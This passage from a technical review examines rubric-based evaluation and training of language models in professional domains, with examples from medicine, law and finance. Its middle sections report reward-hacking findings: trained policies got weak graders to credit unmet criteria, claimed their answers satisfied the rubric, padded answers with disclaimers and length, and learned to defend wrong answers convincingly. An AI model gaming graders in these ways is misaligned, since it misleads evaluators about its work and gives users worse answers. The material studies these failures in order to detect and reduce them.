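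Quality control may not find such omissions. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, an independent expert marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". That can catch a bad criterion, but the marks cover only criteria already in the rubric.

Rubrics can also leave out qualities that experts find hard to put into words. Yang and colleagues suggest that experienced lawyers recognise analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgment but find them difficult to list in advance. The clinicians in the Hyperscribe study had the most trouble writing criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions and who said what.

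In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much written criteria miss. They collected 2.8 million texts and real decisions about them, such as whether a conference accepted a paper or how many votes an answer received. For each of 42 tasks, they trained one model to predict the decisions from scores on written criteria, and another to predict them from both the scores and the text. In law, programming, mathematics and journalism, the criteria captured at least 85% of the preference that the models could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%.

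The result for law is encouraging, but it comes from decisions such as patent approvals and votes on a legal question site, not from advice to clients. AI methods also searched the data for the most predictive criteria, so an expert who writes ten criteria before seeing any answers would probably capture less. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that what the criteria miss is tacit knowledge, only that they tested many other explanations.

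Criteria can also interact. For the headache patient, the advice not to drive matters most if the answer also tells the patient to go to hospital, but a weighted sum gives it 3 points either way. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that if evaluators combine criteria in some other way, assuming a weighted sum can lead to wrong rankings and wrong conclusions about which criteria matter most. In real data, much of the variation in evaluators' judgments could not be explained by any formula based on the criteria scores.

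Some rubrics contain criteria that contradict each other. Physicians found an example while reviewing a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench for *JHealthBench-L* (2026). A 50-year-old with no family history of cancer asks which screening tests to have. Two criteria award 7 points each for listing tests for other conditions and giving general lifestyle advice, while others penalise straying from the question.

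Even a complete list of criteria can produce the wrong ranking if the weights are wrong. *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival to HealthBench, objects that people assigned HealthBench's points without a transparent reason for putting one element above another. Weights are harder to fix when a criterion bundles several requirements, because one weight has to cover them all. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an AI judge flagged as bundled 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark for clinicians' questions. This figure is uncertain because the results depended strongly on which AI judge was used.

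A criterion can also be wrong. *Position* (2026), a critique of medical AI research, used an AI system to compare HealthBench Professional's criteria with clinical guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 had support in the relevant guideline, 67 had none, and 28 contradicted it. The paper allows for an error rate of up to 3% in these checks, about the same as the share of contradictions, so the true number of contradictions could be quite different.

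Finally, criteria can go out of date. In finance, a new company filing can change the correct figure. Benchmarks therefore limit answers to information available by a cutoff date, and moving that date means checking the rubrics again. In medicine, a criterion based on an old guideline could penalise an answer that follows the new one.

### Expert authorship is no guarantee

In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which AI models write rubrics for financial research under general guidance from experts. One model researches each expected figure, and another reopens the sources and recalculates it. The researchers compared the system's rubrics with experts' rubrics for 45 questions from three public benchmarks.

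Three of the 45 expert rubrics contained factual errors. The rubric for a question about the restaurant chain Shake Shack counted changes in two kinds of expense toward restaurant-level profit, a measure that excludes both. The rubric for the Intel question listed revenue declines in two divisions where revenue had grown. The Tesla rubric's figure for car sales in the fourth quarter of 2024 was inconsistent with its other figures, and one analyst identified it as the third-quarter figure.

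Three experienced analysts then compared the two rubrics for each question without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated rubric 107 times and the expert rubric 21 times, with 7 ties. They often complained that the expert rubrics weighted all steps equally, so on one question an answer that stopped halfway, with no usable result, still earned half the points. They also objected to criteria for facts the question had not asked for.

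The analysts worked in-house for the project, so they may have shared its ideas about what a good rubric contains. They also disagreed with each other, one wanting more weight on the final result and another wanting credit for every step. They found faults in the generated rubrics too. One rubric gave half its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, although most of the question was about the share price. Their preference for the generated rubrics is therefore better evidence that experts' rubrics can be improved than that the generated ones are right.

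Expert review did not reliably catch the errors either. Two of the analysts noticed the mistakes in the Shake Shack and Intel rubrics. The third commented only on the weighting and preferred the faulty expert rubric for Shake Shack.

### What a consistency filter removes

Developers sometimes keep only the criteria that graders apply consistently, which can create new gaps in a rubric. For *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected ten AI-written reports on each of 104 financial questions, and AI models proposed 14,450 yes-or-no criteria based on the reports. The researchers kept the 3,687 criteria on which three AI judges agreed for all ten reports. They then removed those that did not distinguish between reports, leaving 2,600 that they call "gold", meaning reproducible and informative, not proven correct. Experts did not write these criteria, but a developer could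 apply the same filter to an expert rubric.

Requiring judges to agree on all ten reports turns small differences in agreement between kinds of criteria into large differences in how many criteria remain. Suppose the judges agree on any one report 90% of the time for simple factual criteria and 80% of the time for criteria about insight. If agreement on each report is independent, 35% of the factual criteria remain (0.9¹⁰), but only 11% of the insight criteria do (0.8¹⁰).

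Verdicts do seem to be less consistent on criteria that require judgment. When an AI judge marked the same reports three times, its verdict changed at least once for 10.0% of judgments about insight and 6.9% of those about following instructions. In *Autorubric* (2026), disagreement was 27.9% on criteria that called for critical analysis and about 21.5% overall, though the criteria were sorted into categories by keyword. The filter is therefore likely to remove more of the criteria that require judgment, which are also the hardest to write.

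It can also remove criteria that people apply consistently. Luan and colleagues had three financial analysts mark a sample of the same criteria and reports. The analysts were unanimous on 245 (40%) of the 616 sampled items on which the AI judges split.

The second filter carries a different risk, which is that an audit may later need some of the criteria it removed. Every report met 1,056 of those 1,087 criteria, so removing them makes the ranking clearer. But if no current answer tells the headache patient to wait, a filter like this would drop the criterion against that advice. If training then led the policy to give that advice, the rubric would miss the fault.

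### Finding a gap with preferences

Experts' pairwise preferences can reveal gaps in a rubric because they are not limited to its criteria. The auditor takes pairs of answers that tie on rubric score, or in which the answer experts rejected scored higher, and tests whether features outside the rubric predict the experts' choices. Ties may be common, since most comparisons on single criteria in JudgmentBench were ties.

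The table continues the headache example with invented data. Pair 1 is the original pair, and the other seven are answers to similar patients.

| Pair | Rubric favours | Physicians chose | Only answer with the right dose | Earlier emergency advice | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A | A | B |
| 2 | tie | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | tie | B | B | A | B |
| 4 | A | B | B | B | A |
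| 5 | tie | B | neither | B | A |
| 6 | tie | A | neither | A | A |
| 7 | B | A | A | B | B |
| 8 | tie | B | neither | B | B |
| Matches physicians' choice | 0 of 3 | | 5 of 5 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

When only one answer gave the right dose, the physicians always chose it, even in pairs 3 and 7, where the other answer gave the emergency advice earlier. When the doses did not differ, they chose the answer with the earlier emergency advice all three times. The rubric may therefore be missing criteria for correct dosing and early emergency advice, and the dose seems to matter more.

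Length appears to make no difference, at four out of eight, but that is misleading. In pairs 1, 4 and 7, the longer answer was also the one with the higher rubric score. Those pairs are in the table only because the physicians rejected the higher-scoring answer, so the longer answer was bound to lose. In the five tied pairs, it won four times. To avoid this trap, the auditor can fit a formula to all pairs, including those on which the rubric and the experts agree:

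$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\beta\,\Delta s + \gamma\,\Delta f)$$

Here $\Delta s$ is A's lead in rubric score, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between A and B in the unlisted feature. For the dose, $\Delta f$ is 1 if only A gives the right dose, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. If $\gamma$ is clearly different from zero, the feature helps predict the experts' choices even after accounting for the rubric score. Adding a term for length helps show whether the dose matters independently of length.

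Testing many features also produces false discoveries. An irrelevant feature that differs in five pairs has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five choices. If 20 such features are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one matches all five. The auditor should therefore confirm any finding on new pairs.

An auditor can ask experts to suggest features to test, or use software to search for them. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) presents a method that finds differences between two answers, describes them in readable terms and checks how well they predict the preferred answer. The paper focuses on AI judges' preferences, but an auditor could try the same method on experts' choices.

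Spangher and colleagues add ways to check whether the search was thorough. They screen out spurious features, such as the time of day when someone posted a text. They also estimate the value of criteria that the search has not found, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If most of the criteria proposed in the last round of the search had already come up, few probably remain. Leaving aside an allowance for rare but valuable criteria, the estimate is at most

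$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1 - \mu}$$

where $G$ is the improvement in prediction from the last round and $\mu$ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the last round added 2 percentage points of accuracy and 10% of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria would add at most about 0.2 points. If a model that reads the full text still predicts much better than the criteria do, something is missing that the search could not put into words.

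### Preferences have hidden gaps too

Other experts can at least check a rubric for omissions and errors. Analysts, for example, could find and correct the mistake in the Shake Shack rubric. If its author had compared two answers instead, the same misunderstanding might have led to the wrong choice without being recorded. Nagl notes that a preference alone also doesn't give an answer a grade that stays the same when the set of answers changes.

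Expert preferences can depend on features that nobody has named or would defend. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared AI-written literature surveys separately on outline, content and references. Their choices suggest that titles and headings partly influenced how they judged content. The lawyers' possible preference for length in JudgmentBench may be a similar habit. A test for features missing from a rubric would also detect such habits, so experts should review each candidate feature before anyone adds it.

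More specific rubrics close part of the gap. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues used 490 pairs of medical answers, one correct and one with an error. Rubrics that listed expected facts separated the two better than general rubrics and reduced the advantage of stronger AI graders over weaker ones. On the hardest errors, removing the fact-checking criteria lowered the success rate from 79% to 66%, counting each tie as half a success, and raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%. But the specific rubrics still missed some errors, even though the model that wrote them had the relevant medical facts. Criteria aimed at known types of error also helped, but they flagged some of the original answers too, and someone had to anticipate the error.

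Writing specific criteria for every request takes expert time. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) try to reduce that time by condensing physicians' criteria from HealthBench into 29 reusable ones. An AI model then selects those relevant to each request. Short case-specific rubrics can also be fairly quick to write. The clinicians in the Hyperscribe study spent about 18 minutes on each accepted rubric, or $29.50 at $100 an hour, while a ClinConsensus case and its 30-criterion rubric took many hours.

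## Can a model score higher on a rubric while answering worse?

A model can score higher on a rubric while answering worse, according to AI judges. In two studies from 2026, researchers trained a model on medical rubrics and its rubric scores rose, but AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the answers it gave before this training. No physician compared the answers in either study, so the evidence that they got worse comes only from AI judges.

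A policy can score higher while answering worse if it gets the model grader to mark unmet criteria as met, or if it meets the criteria but neglects whatever they leave out. A better grader helps only with the first problem. These studies used a grader with a rubric in place of a reward model, so their findings apply to reward models only by analogy.

### Fooling the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated the two routes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical requests from RubricHub, a public collection with AI-written rubrics. One training run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then scored the same answers against the same criteria, so any difference in scores had to come from the graders.

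Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

With the weak grader, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in a parallel run on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies two and four times as large showed the same rise under the weak grader.

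The rate could rise even if the grader made no more mistakes than before, because mistakes make up a larger share of new credit once real improvements run out. But other scores also point to a real problem. The weak grader's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, graded by a different model, the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

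Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error, illustrated here with constructed criteria for the headache patient.

| Grader's error | Share | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Sends the patient to emergency care and says not to drive" gets credit for the first half alone |
| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Explains why the headache is urgent" gets credit because the answer recommends emergency care |
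| Matches the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | "Names bleeding around the brain" gets credit for "a serious problem in the head" |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. AI models also described and sorted the errors, so the categories may partly reflect how those models explain mistakes. Still, rubric authors can reduce the first kind of error by splitting compound criteria.

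A policy can also earn a high score by asserting that its answer is correct or satisfies the rubric, as *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes. To correct the scores, the researchers had a grader quote the text that supported each criterion. They removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one.

### Meeting the criteria at the expense of the answer

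To study the second route, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the untrained model's. The panel chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Neither comparison ended in a tie on 432 of the 500 prompts, and on 304 of those (70%) the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it.

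The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly reward completeness. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. During training, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a health professional, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a policy can add one to almost any medical answer.

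Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the imbalance arises because rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given request, longer answers met more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many absence-based criteria they met. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall, and the share that was false was no larger. Even so, a single wrong dose can harm a patient when the rest of the answer is correct.

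The changes happened together, but these results don't show that the imbalance caused the decline. The researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics and ran each configuration only once.

The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria and absence-based criteria carry more weight. The same policy's score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. On the 718 prompts without a tie, the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model 57% of the time, and their average overall rating fell by 0.24 points.

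The judges' instructions may have contributed to the reversal. Judges had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used these instructions and a different set to judge several policies trained to avoid rubric gaming. One policy beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. They did not report results under the second set for a policy trained on the ordinary rubric score, so it is unclear whether the reversal would still appear with different instructions.

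### Why a weighted sum encourages this

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar decline on physician-written criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical rubrics, then scored its answers on two parts of HealthBench. The score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria written for individual conversations, which they call coverage, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the 34 consensus criteria, which they call appropriateness. A model twice the size showed the same pattern.

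The trained policy answered a question about a baby with a fever in 10,890 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion is that the emergency referral should not be buried in a long or unclear answer.

The researchers trace the problem to additive aggregation. Suppose every weight is positive and the policy meets criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$. The expected reward, and the gain from making one criterion more likely, are

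$$E[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial E[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The gain from meeting a criterion depends only on its weight, not on how hard it is to meet or whether the answer gets the essentials right. A policy therefore gains most by collecting the points that are easiest for it. In the headache rubric, an answer that omits the emergency advice but meets the other three positive criteria scores 11/21 (0.52), while one that gives only the emergency advice scores 10/21 (0.48).

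The researchers tested for this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and adding an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing the answer changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of the deletion and the added test are no larger than noise.

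Their alternative, ProRubric, puts the criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer complies with everything in it:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}, \qquad W_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids the fault in a negative one. A single zero makes the whole product zero. If the criteria are met independently, the gain from improving one of them is

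$$\frac{\partial E[\tilde{R}]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Suppose one group contains the emergency advice (10 points) and the question about warning signs (5 points), and another contains the two remaining positive criteria. Under the ordinary sum, asking about warning signs always adds 5 points. With grouping, it adds an average of 1.5 points if the policy gives the emergency advice in 10% of its answers, and 13.5 points if it gives it in 90%. The score of the answer that omits the emergency advice drops from 0.52 to 0.29. But the rule is harsh, because an answer that gives only the emergency advice now scores zero.

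An AI model sorts each rubric into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a paragraph. It also adds a failure clause, which specifies a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit.

### What regrouping recovered

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
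| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion on appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of those points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the total. Answers from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model.

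A grader that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, as did a version with partial credit for each group, so the results do not show that the criteria in a group need to be scored all or nothing. These methods have in common only that the grader judges several criteria together. Grouping also helped less in science, where it recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

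The researchers rule out length as the cause because answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so returning to the original length might have helped. Length does not explain the advantage of training on the overall score, which produced answers that averaged 10,700 characters and were still more appropriate than the shortened ones.

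The size of the drop depends heavily on the grader. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On the same consensus criteria, the drop was 19 points with GPT-5.6-luna and only 8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader.

### Omission or aggregation?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the decline to what rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to how the scores are added up. The 8.9 points recovered by grouping support the second explanation, because grouping kept the same criteria and changed only how their scores were added up.

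But the same study also provides evidence for omission. The researchers recovered 8.2 points, almost as many as with grouping, by adding one criterion to the ordinary sum: whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within scope and suited the person asking. They do not count this criterion as part of ProRubric because it closely resembles what the consensus criteria test. That is a fair reason not to credit their method with the gain, but the omission explanation still predicts it. ProRubric and the new criterion together recovered 17.1 points, so each seems to address a different part of the problem.

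Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, show that a policy can also get worse on a quality that the rubric does include. Their chat rubrics contained criteria for conciseness, yet scores on those criteria fell steadily while the total rose, because other qualities carried more weight. They grouped the criteria by quality, compared answers on each quality separately and weighted every quality equally. Late in training, this raised the average score on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5, and on HealthBench from 53.8 to 55.7. The smaller gain on HealthBench fits their explanation, since the medical rubrics were already the most balanced.

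If the marks for each criterion are available, an auditor can fix a grouping fault by regrouping them and recalculating the scores, without asking the experts for anything more. Fixing an omission takes more work because it requires writing a new criterion and marking every answer against it.

### Rewarding precision and dropping criteria

An ordinary rubric score measures recall, meaning the share of the desired content that an answer includes. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary, and combine the two:

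$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision, $R$ is recall, and a $\beta$ above 1 gives recall more weight. With $\beta = 1$, a bloated answer with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.3 scores 0.45, while a more concise answer with 0.6 on both scores 0.6.

On RubricHub's medical test set, a policy trained on the ordinary score beat the untrained model in 3.1% of comparisons made without a rubric. A policy trained on the combined reward with $\beta = 1$ won 68.0%. Its recall was slightly lower (32.5% instead of 35.7%), but its precision was about twice as high (53.2% instead of 25.5%), and its answers averaged 3,533 characters instead of 9,195.

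These win rates come from GPT-5.4 with instructions that favour concise answers, though the combined reward also did well under the alternative instructions. A deeper problem is that the method counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet a rubric criterion. If the rubric omits a warning sign, a sentence about that sign will lower the answer's precision. The method therefore discourages padding but can also penalise an answer for including something useful that the rubric left out.

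Adding general criteria for correctness and necessity to the ordinary sum barely helped, with a win rate of 4.3%. This seems to conflict with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where the extra criterion did help. The difference may be due to weight, since that criterion counted as much as an average ProRubric group, or between a fifth and a half of the original rubric's total. The studies also measured success differently.

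Another remedy makes it harder for the policy to rely on any particular criterion. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They scored all answers to a request on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stayed fair. A stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used the full rubrics to mark the policies' answers on other benchmarks. Late in training, dropout raised scores by up to 3 points on a difficult subset of HealthBench and up to 7 on science questions.

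Dropout mostly slows the decline. For the largest medical policy, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% without dropout and 31.5% with half the criteria removed, while the averages late in the run were 28.2% and 30.1%, respectively. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the peak without a panel. They have the policy write answers while it can see the rubric, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This measure correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97). But neither method corrects for what the full rubric omits.

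### Adjusting scores for length

HealthBench Professional subtracts points for long answers. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the rubric score, with 1 as full marks, and $\ell$ is the answer's length in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a shorter one gains slightly, and one of 5,000 loses 0.09. An answer as long as the one about the baby's fever would lose 0.26. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that the adjustment applies to each answer before averaging, and that only the final average is limited to the reporting range. The adjustment takes about 7 points out of 100 off the score of KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,400 characters, and about 3 points off that of GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers averaged about 3,100.

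The right size for the length penalty is uncertain. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and found that scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. This is twice HealthBench Professional's penalty of 0.029, although the two benchmarks use different rubrics. The researchers used their estimate to adjust ten models' scores, but caution that the adjustment does not remove the influence of length.

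A length penalty can also be too severe. In *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, longer replies to the same task tended to score higher on rubrics weighted by clinicians (a correlation of 0.43). But including a crisis line or a safety plan makes a reply longer, so a penalty that removed the whole association between length and score would also remove credit for some of what the clinicians wanted.

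Developers can also tune their answers to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical AI system whose developers told it to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters because of HealthBench Professional's adjustment. The system's average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. In the paper's data, answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters had a mean rubric score of 0.71, against 0.68 for those in the target range. If these are scores before the adjustment, the penalty turns the longer answers' 0.03 lead into a 0.03 deficit. A higher adjusted score would therefore not prove that the answers became more useful, though they may have.

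If the request sets a length limit, graders don't have to choose a penalty for long responses. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, the correlation between a model's average response length and its score was 0.26 with a limit and 0.70 without one. Removing the limit also changed the ranking, moving Claude Opus 5 from third to first.

### Comparisons can be gamed too

Training a policy to win comparisons rewards anything that sways the judge, whether or not it improves the answer. When the weaker answers were longer, lawyers in JudgmentBench preferred them more than half the time. The policy that Wen and colleagues trained on public preferences learned to defend wrong answers convincingly.

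AI judges have similar weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) lists preferences for citations, a confident tone and specific details such as numbers and technical terms, whether or not the content is right. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three AI judges favoured answers the researchers had padded with filler, while a Claude model slightly favoured the originals. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports signs that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 prefer long answers even where people chose the concise one.

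*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports science results in which a judge's overall preference differed sharply from its judgment of a specific quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. But when the researchers asked it only whether an answer avoided repetition and unhelpful material, at most 1% of the trained answers it had preferred passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. GPT-5.6-luna compared the same two models' answers and preferred the untrained one in 90% of the pairs it decided. DeepSeek's choice may be defensible, since the trained answers were more complete, but an audit using only DeepSeek would have reached the opposite conclusion from one using only GPT-5.6-luna.

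Telling the judge to consider more than the rubric can reduce the problem. Ryu and colleagues also trained a policy on pairwise preferences from an AI judge told to consider correctness and necessity as well as the rubric. The policy's answers averaged only 3,584 characters and beat the untrained model's in 65.4% of comparisons, but they covered less of the rubric, with a recall of 27.5%.

### Choosing evidence the policy has not been trained to satisfy

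A high score is weak evidence of quality if the model was trained on the same rubric or a similar one, even if different people wrote it. The policies in both main studies trained on RubricHub, yet their HealthBench scores also rose, probably because most HealthBench criteria, like RubricHub's, reward including more relevant content. An auditor therefore needs held-out criteria that test something different, such as the consensus criteria that checked whether the answer made the right decision for the user.

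The criteria must also stay secret. When Mahmoud and colleagues showed the untrained medical model each rubric before it answered, its score from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75. When the model answered without seeing the rubric, training never raised its score above 0.38. A developer who knows the audit criteria could therefore raise a model's score more by putting them in its instructions than these researchers did by training on thousands of rubrics.

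New expert comparisons do not depend on a list of criteria that a developer could have trained on. An auditor could ask physicians to compare answers from before and after training, all written under the same length limit, without telling them which is which. If the physicians preferred the answer from before training in 78 of 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, so 100 pairs would be enough to detect a reversal as large as the one the AI judges reported.

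The pairs used to audit a reward model should include answers from late in training, when the policy has had time to learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Pairwise comparisons matter most if the reward model learned from rubrics like the auditor's, because the reward model and the auditor's rubrics may then miss the same faults.

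## Can a model grader stand in for the experts?

A model grader can replace an additional expert on most rubric criteria. In medicine, law and finance, the best graders agree with an expert's marks about as often as another expert does. Graders do worse at choosing between two pieces of difficult professional work, and on proposals for AI safety research the best model did little better than guessing. A grader that matches experts on average may still miss the same serious fault every time.

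### How researchers check a grader

To check a model grader that uses a rubric, researchers have the grader and several experts mark the same answers on the same criteria. They compare the grader's marks with each expert's, and the experts' marks with each other. For pairwise preferences, they make the same comparisons using each one's choices between two answers.

Agreement between experts is the usual yardstick, but it is no more a ceiling for a grader than for a reward model. Suppose that two raters are right with probabilities $a$ and $g$ on yes-or-no questions, and that their errors are independent. Their agreement is then

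$$A = ag + (1-a)(1-g), \qquad \text{so} \qquad 2A - 1 = (2a-1)(2g-1)$$

If every expert is right 90% of the time, two experts agree on 82% of questions, but a grader that is always right would agree with each expert on 90%.

### Marking criteria

OpenAI compared the marks of HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians' marks on the consensus criteria. The grader's macro F1 was 0.709, within the range of the physicians themselves. That figure can be translated into kappa, because for any two raters who mark the same items

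$$\text{macro } F_1 \le \frac{1 + \kappa}{2}$$

with equality when both mark the same share of criteria "met". A macro F1 of 0.709 therefore implies a kappa of at least 0.42 if it comes from one pooled set of marks. The physicians' kappa with each other, by the estimates given earlier, is 0.36 to 0.38. The grader did well by this yardstick, but the yardstick is low.

Experts agree more in *PRBench*, which covers law and finance. Two experts and three model graders marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. Each rater gave about 3,500 marks, based on the benchmark's average of nearly 18 criteria per task.

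| Rater | Kappa with experts | Macro F1 with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score slightly higher than the other expert on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. The two expert figures cannot come from the same set of marks, because a kappa of 0.589 allows a macro F1 of at most 0.795. The researchers may have averaged them differently. This discrepancy hardly affects the conclusion, because chance alone could move a kappa based on 3,500 marks by about 0.03 either way, so the two best graders and the experts are too close to separate. Claude Haiku 4.5 is clearly worse, so a good result for one grader doesn't mean another will do as well with the same rubric.

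The rubric's wording probably contributes to the good results. *PRBench* instructed experts to put only one requirement in each criterion, include all the information needed to mark it, and write it so that most readers would agree on the verdict. A grader needs much less legal skill to decide whether an answer names the right filing deadline than to decide whether the answer is good.

*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed similar rules for 649 questions on Chinese law. Three legal experts marked six models' answers to 50 of the questions, and the grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with them on 79.4% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. *PRBench* reports the same kappa, but for agreement between experts. *LEXRUBRIC* does not report how often its experts agreed with each other, so there is no expert baseline against which to compare its grader.

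The experts may also have marked less carefully than they should have. The marking cost about $221 in total, or $1.50 per question for each expert, who had to read six long answers and mark roughly 19 criteria on each. At $20 an hour, $1.50 pays for four and a half minutes. Writing and checking the benchmark's reference answers and rubrics cost about $154,000, so the researchers could have paid for far more careful validation with a small fraction of the budget.

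### Scoring a whole piece of work

Model graders do much worse without a rubric. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy et al., 2026) tests AI agents on building complete financial spreadsheets, such as one evaluating a buyout of the games company Electronic Arts. Finance professionals needed an average of 18.3 hours per spreadsheet. For ten tasks, experts graded spreadsheets by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a human professional, spending over two and a half hours on each task.

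Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the work, using tools to read spreadsheets and look up company filings. Its scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.20 when it had only a rough scale from 0 to 100, and at 0.62 when it received the experts' detailed rubric one category at a time.

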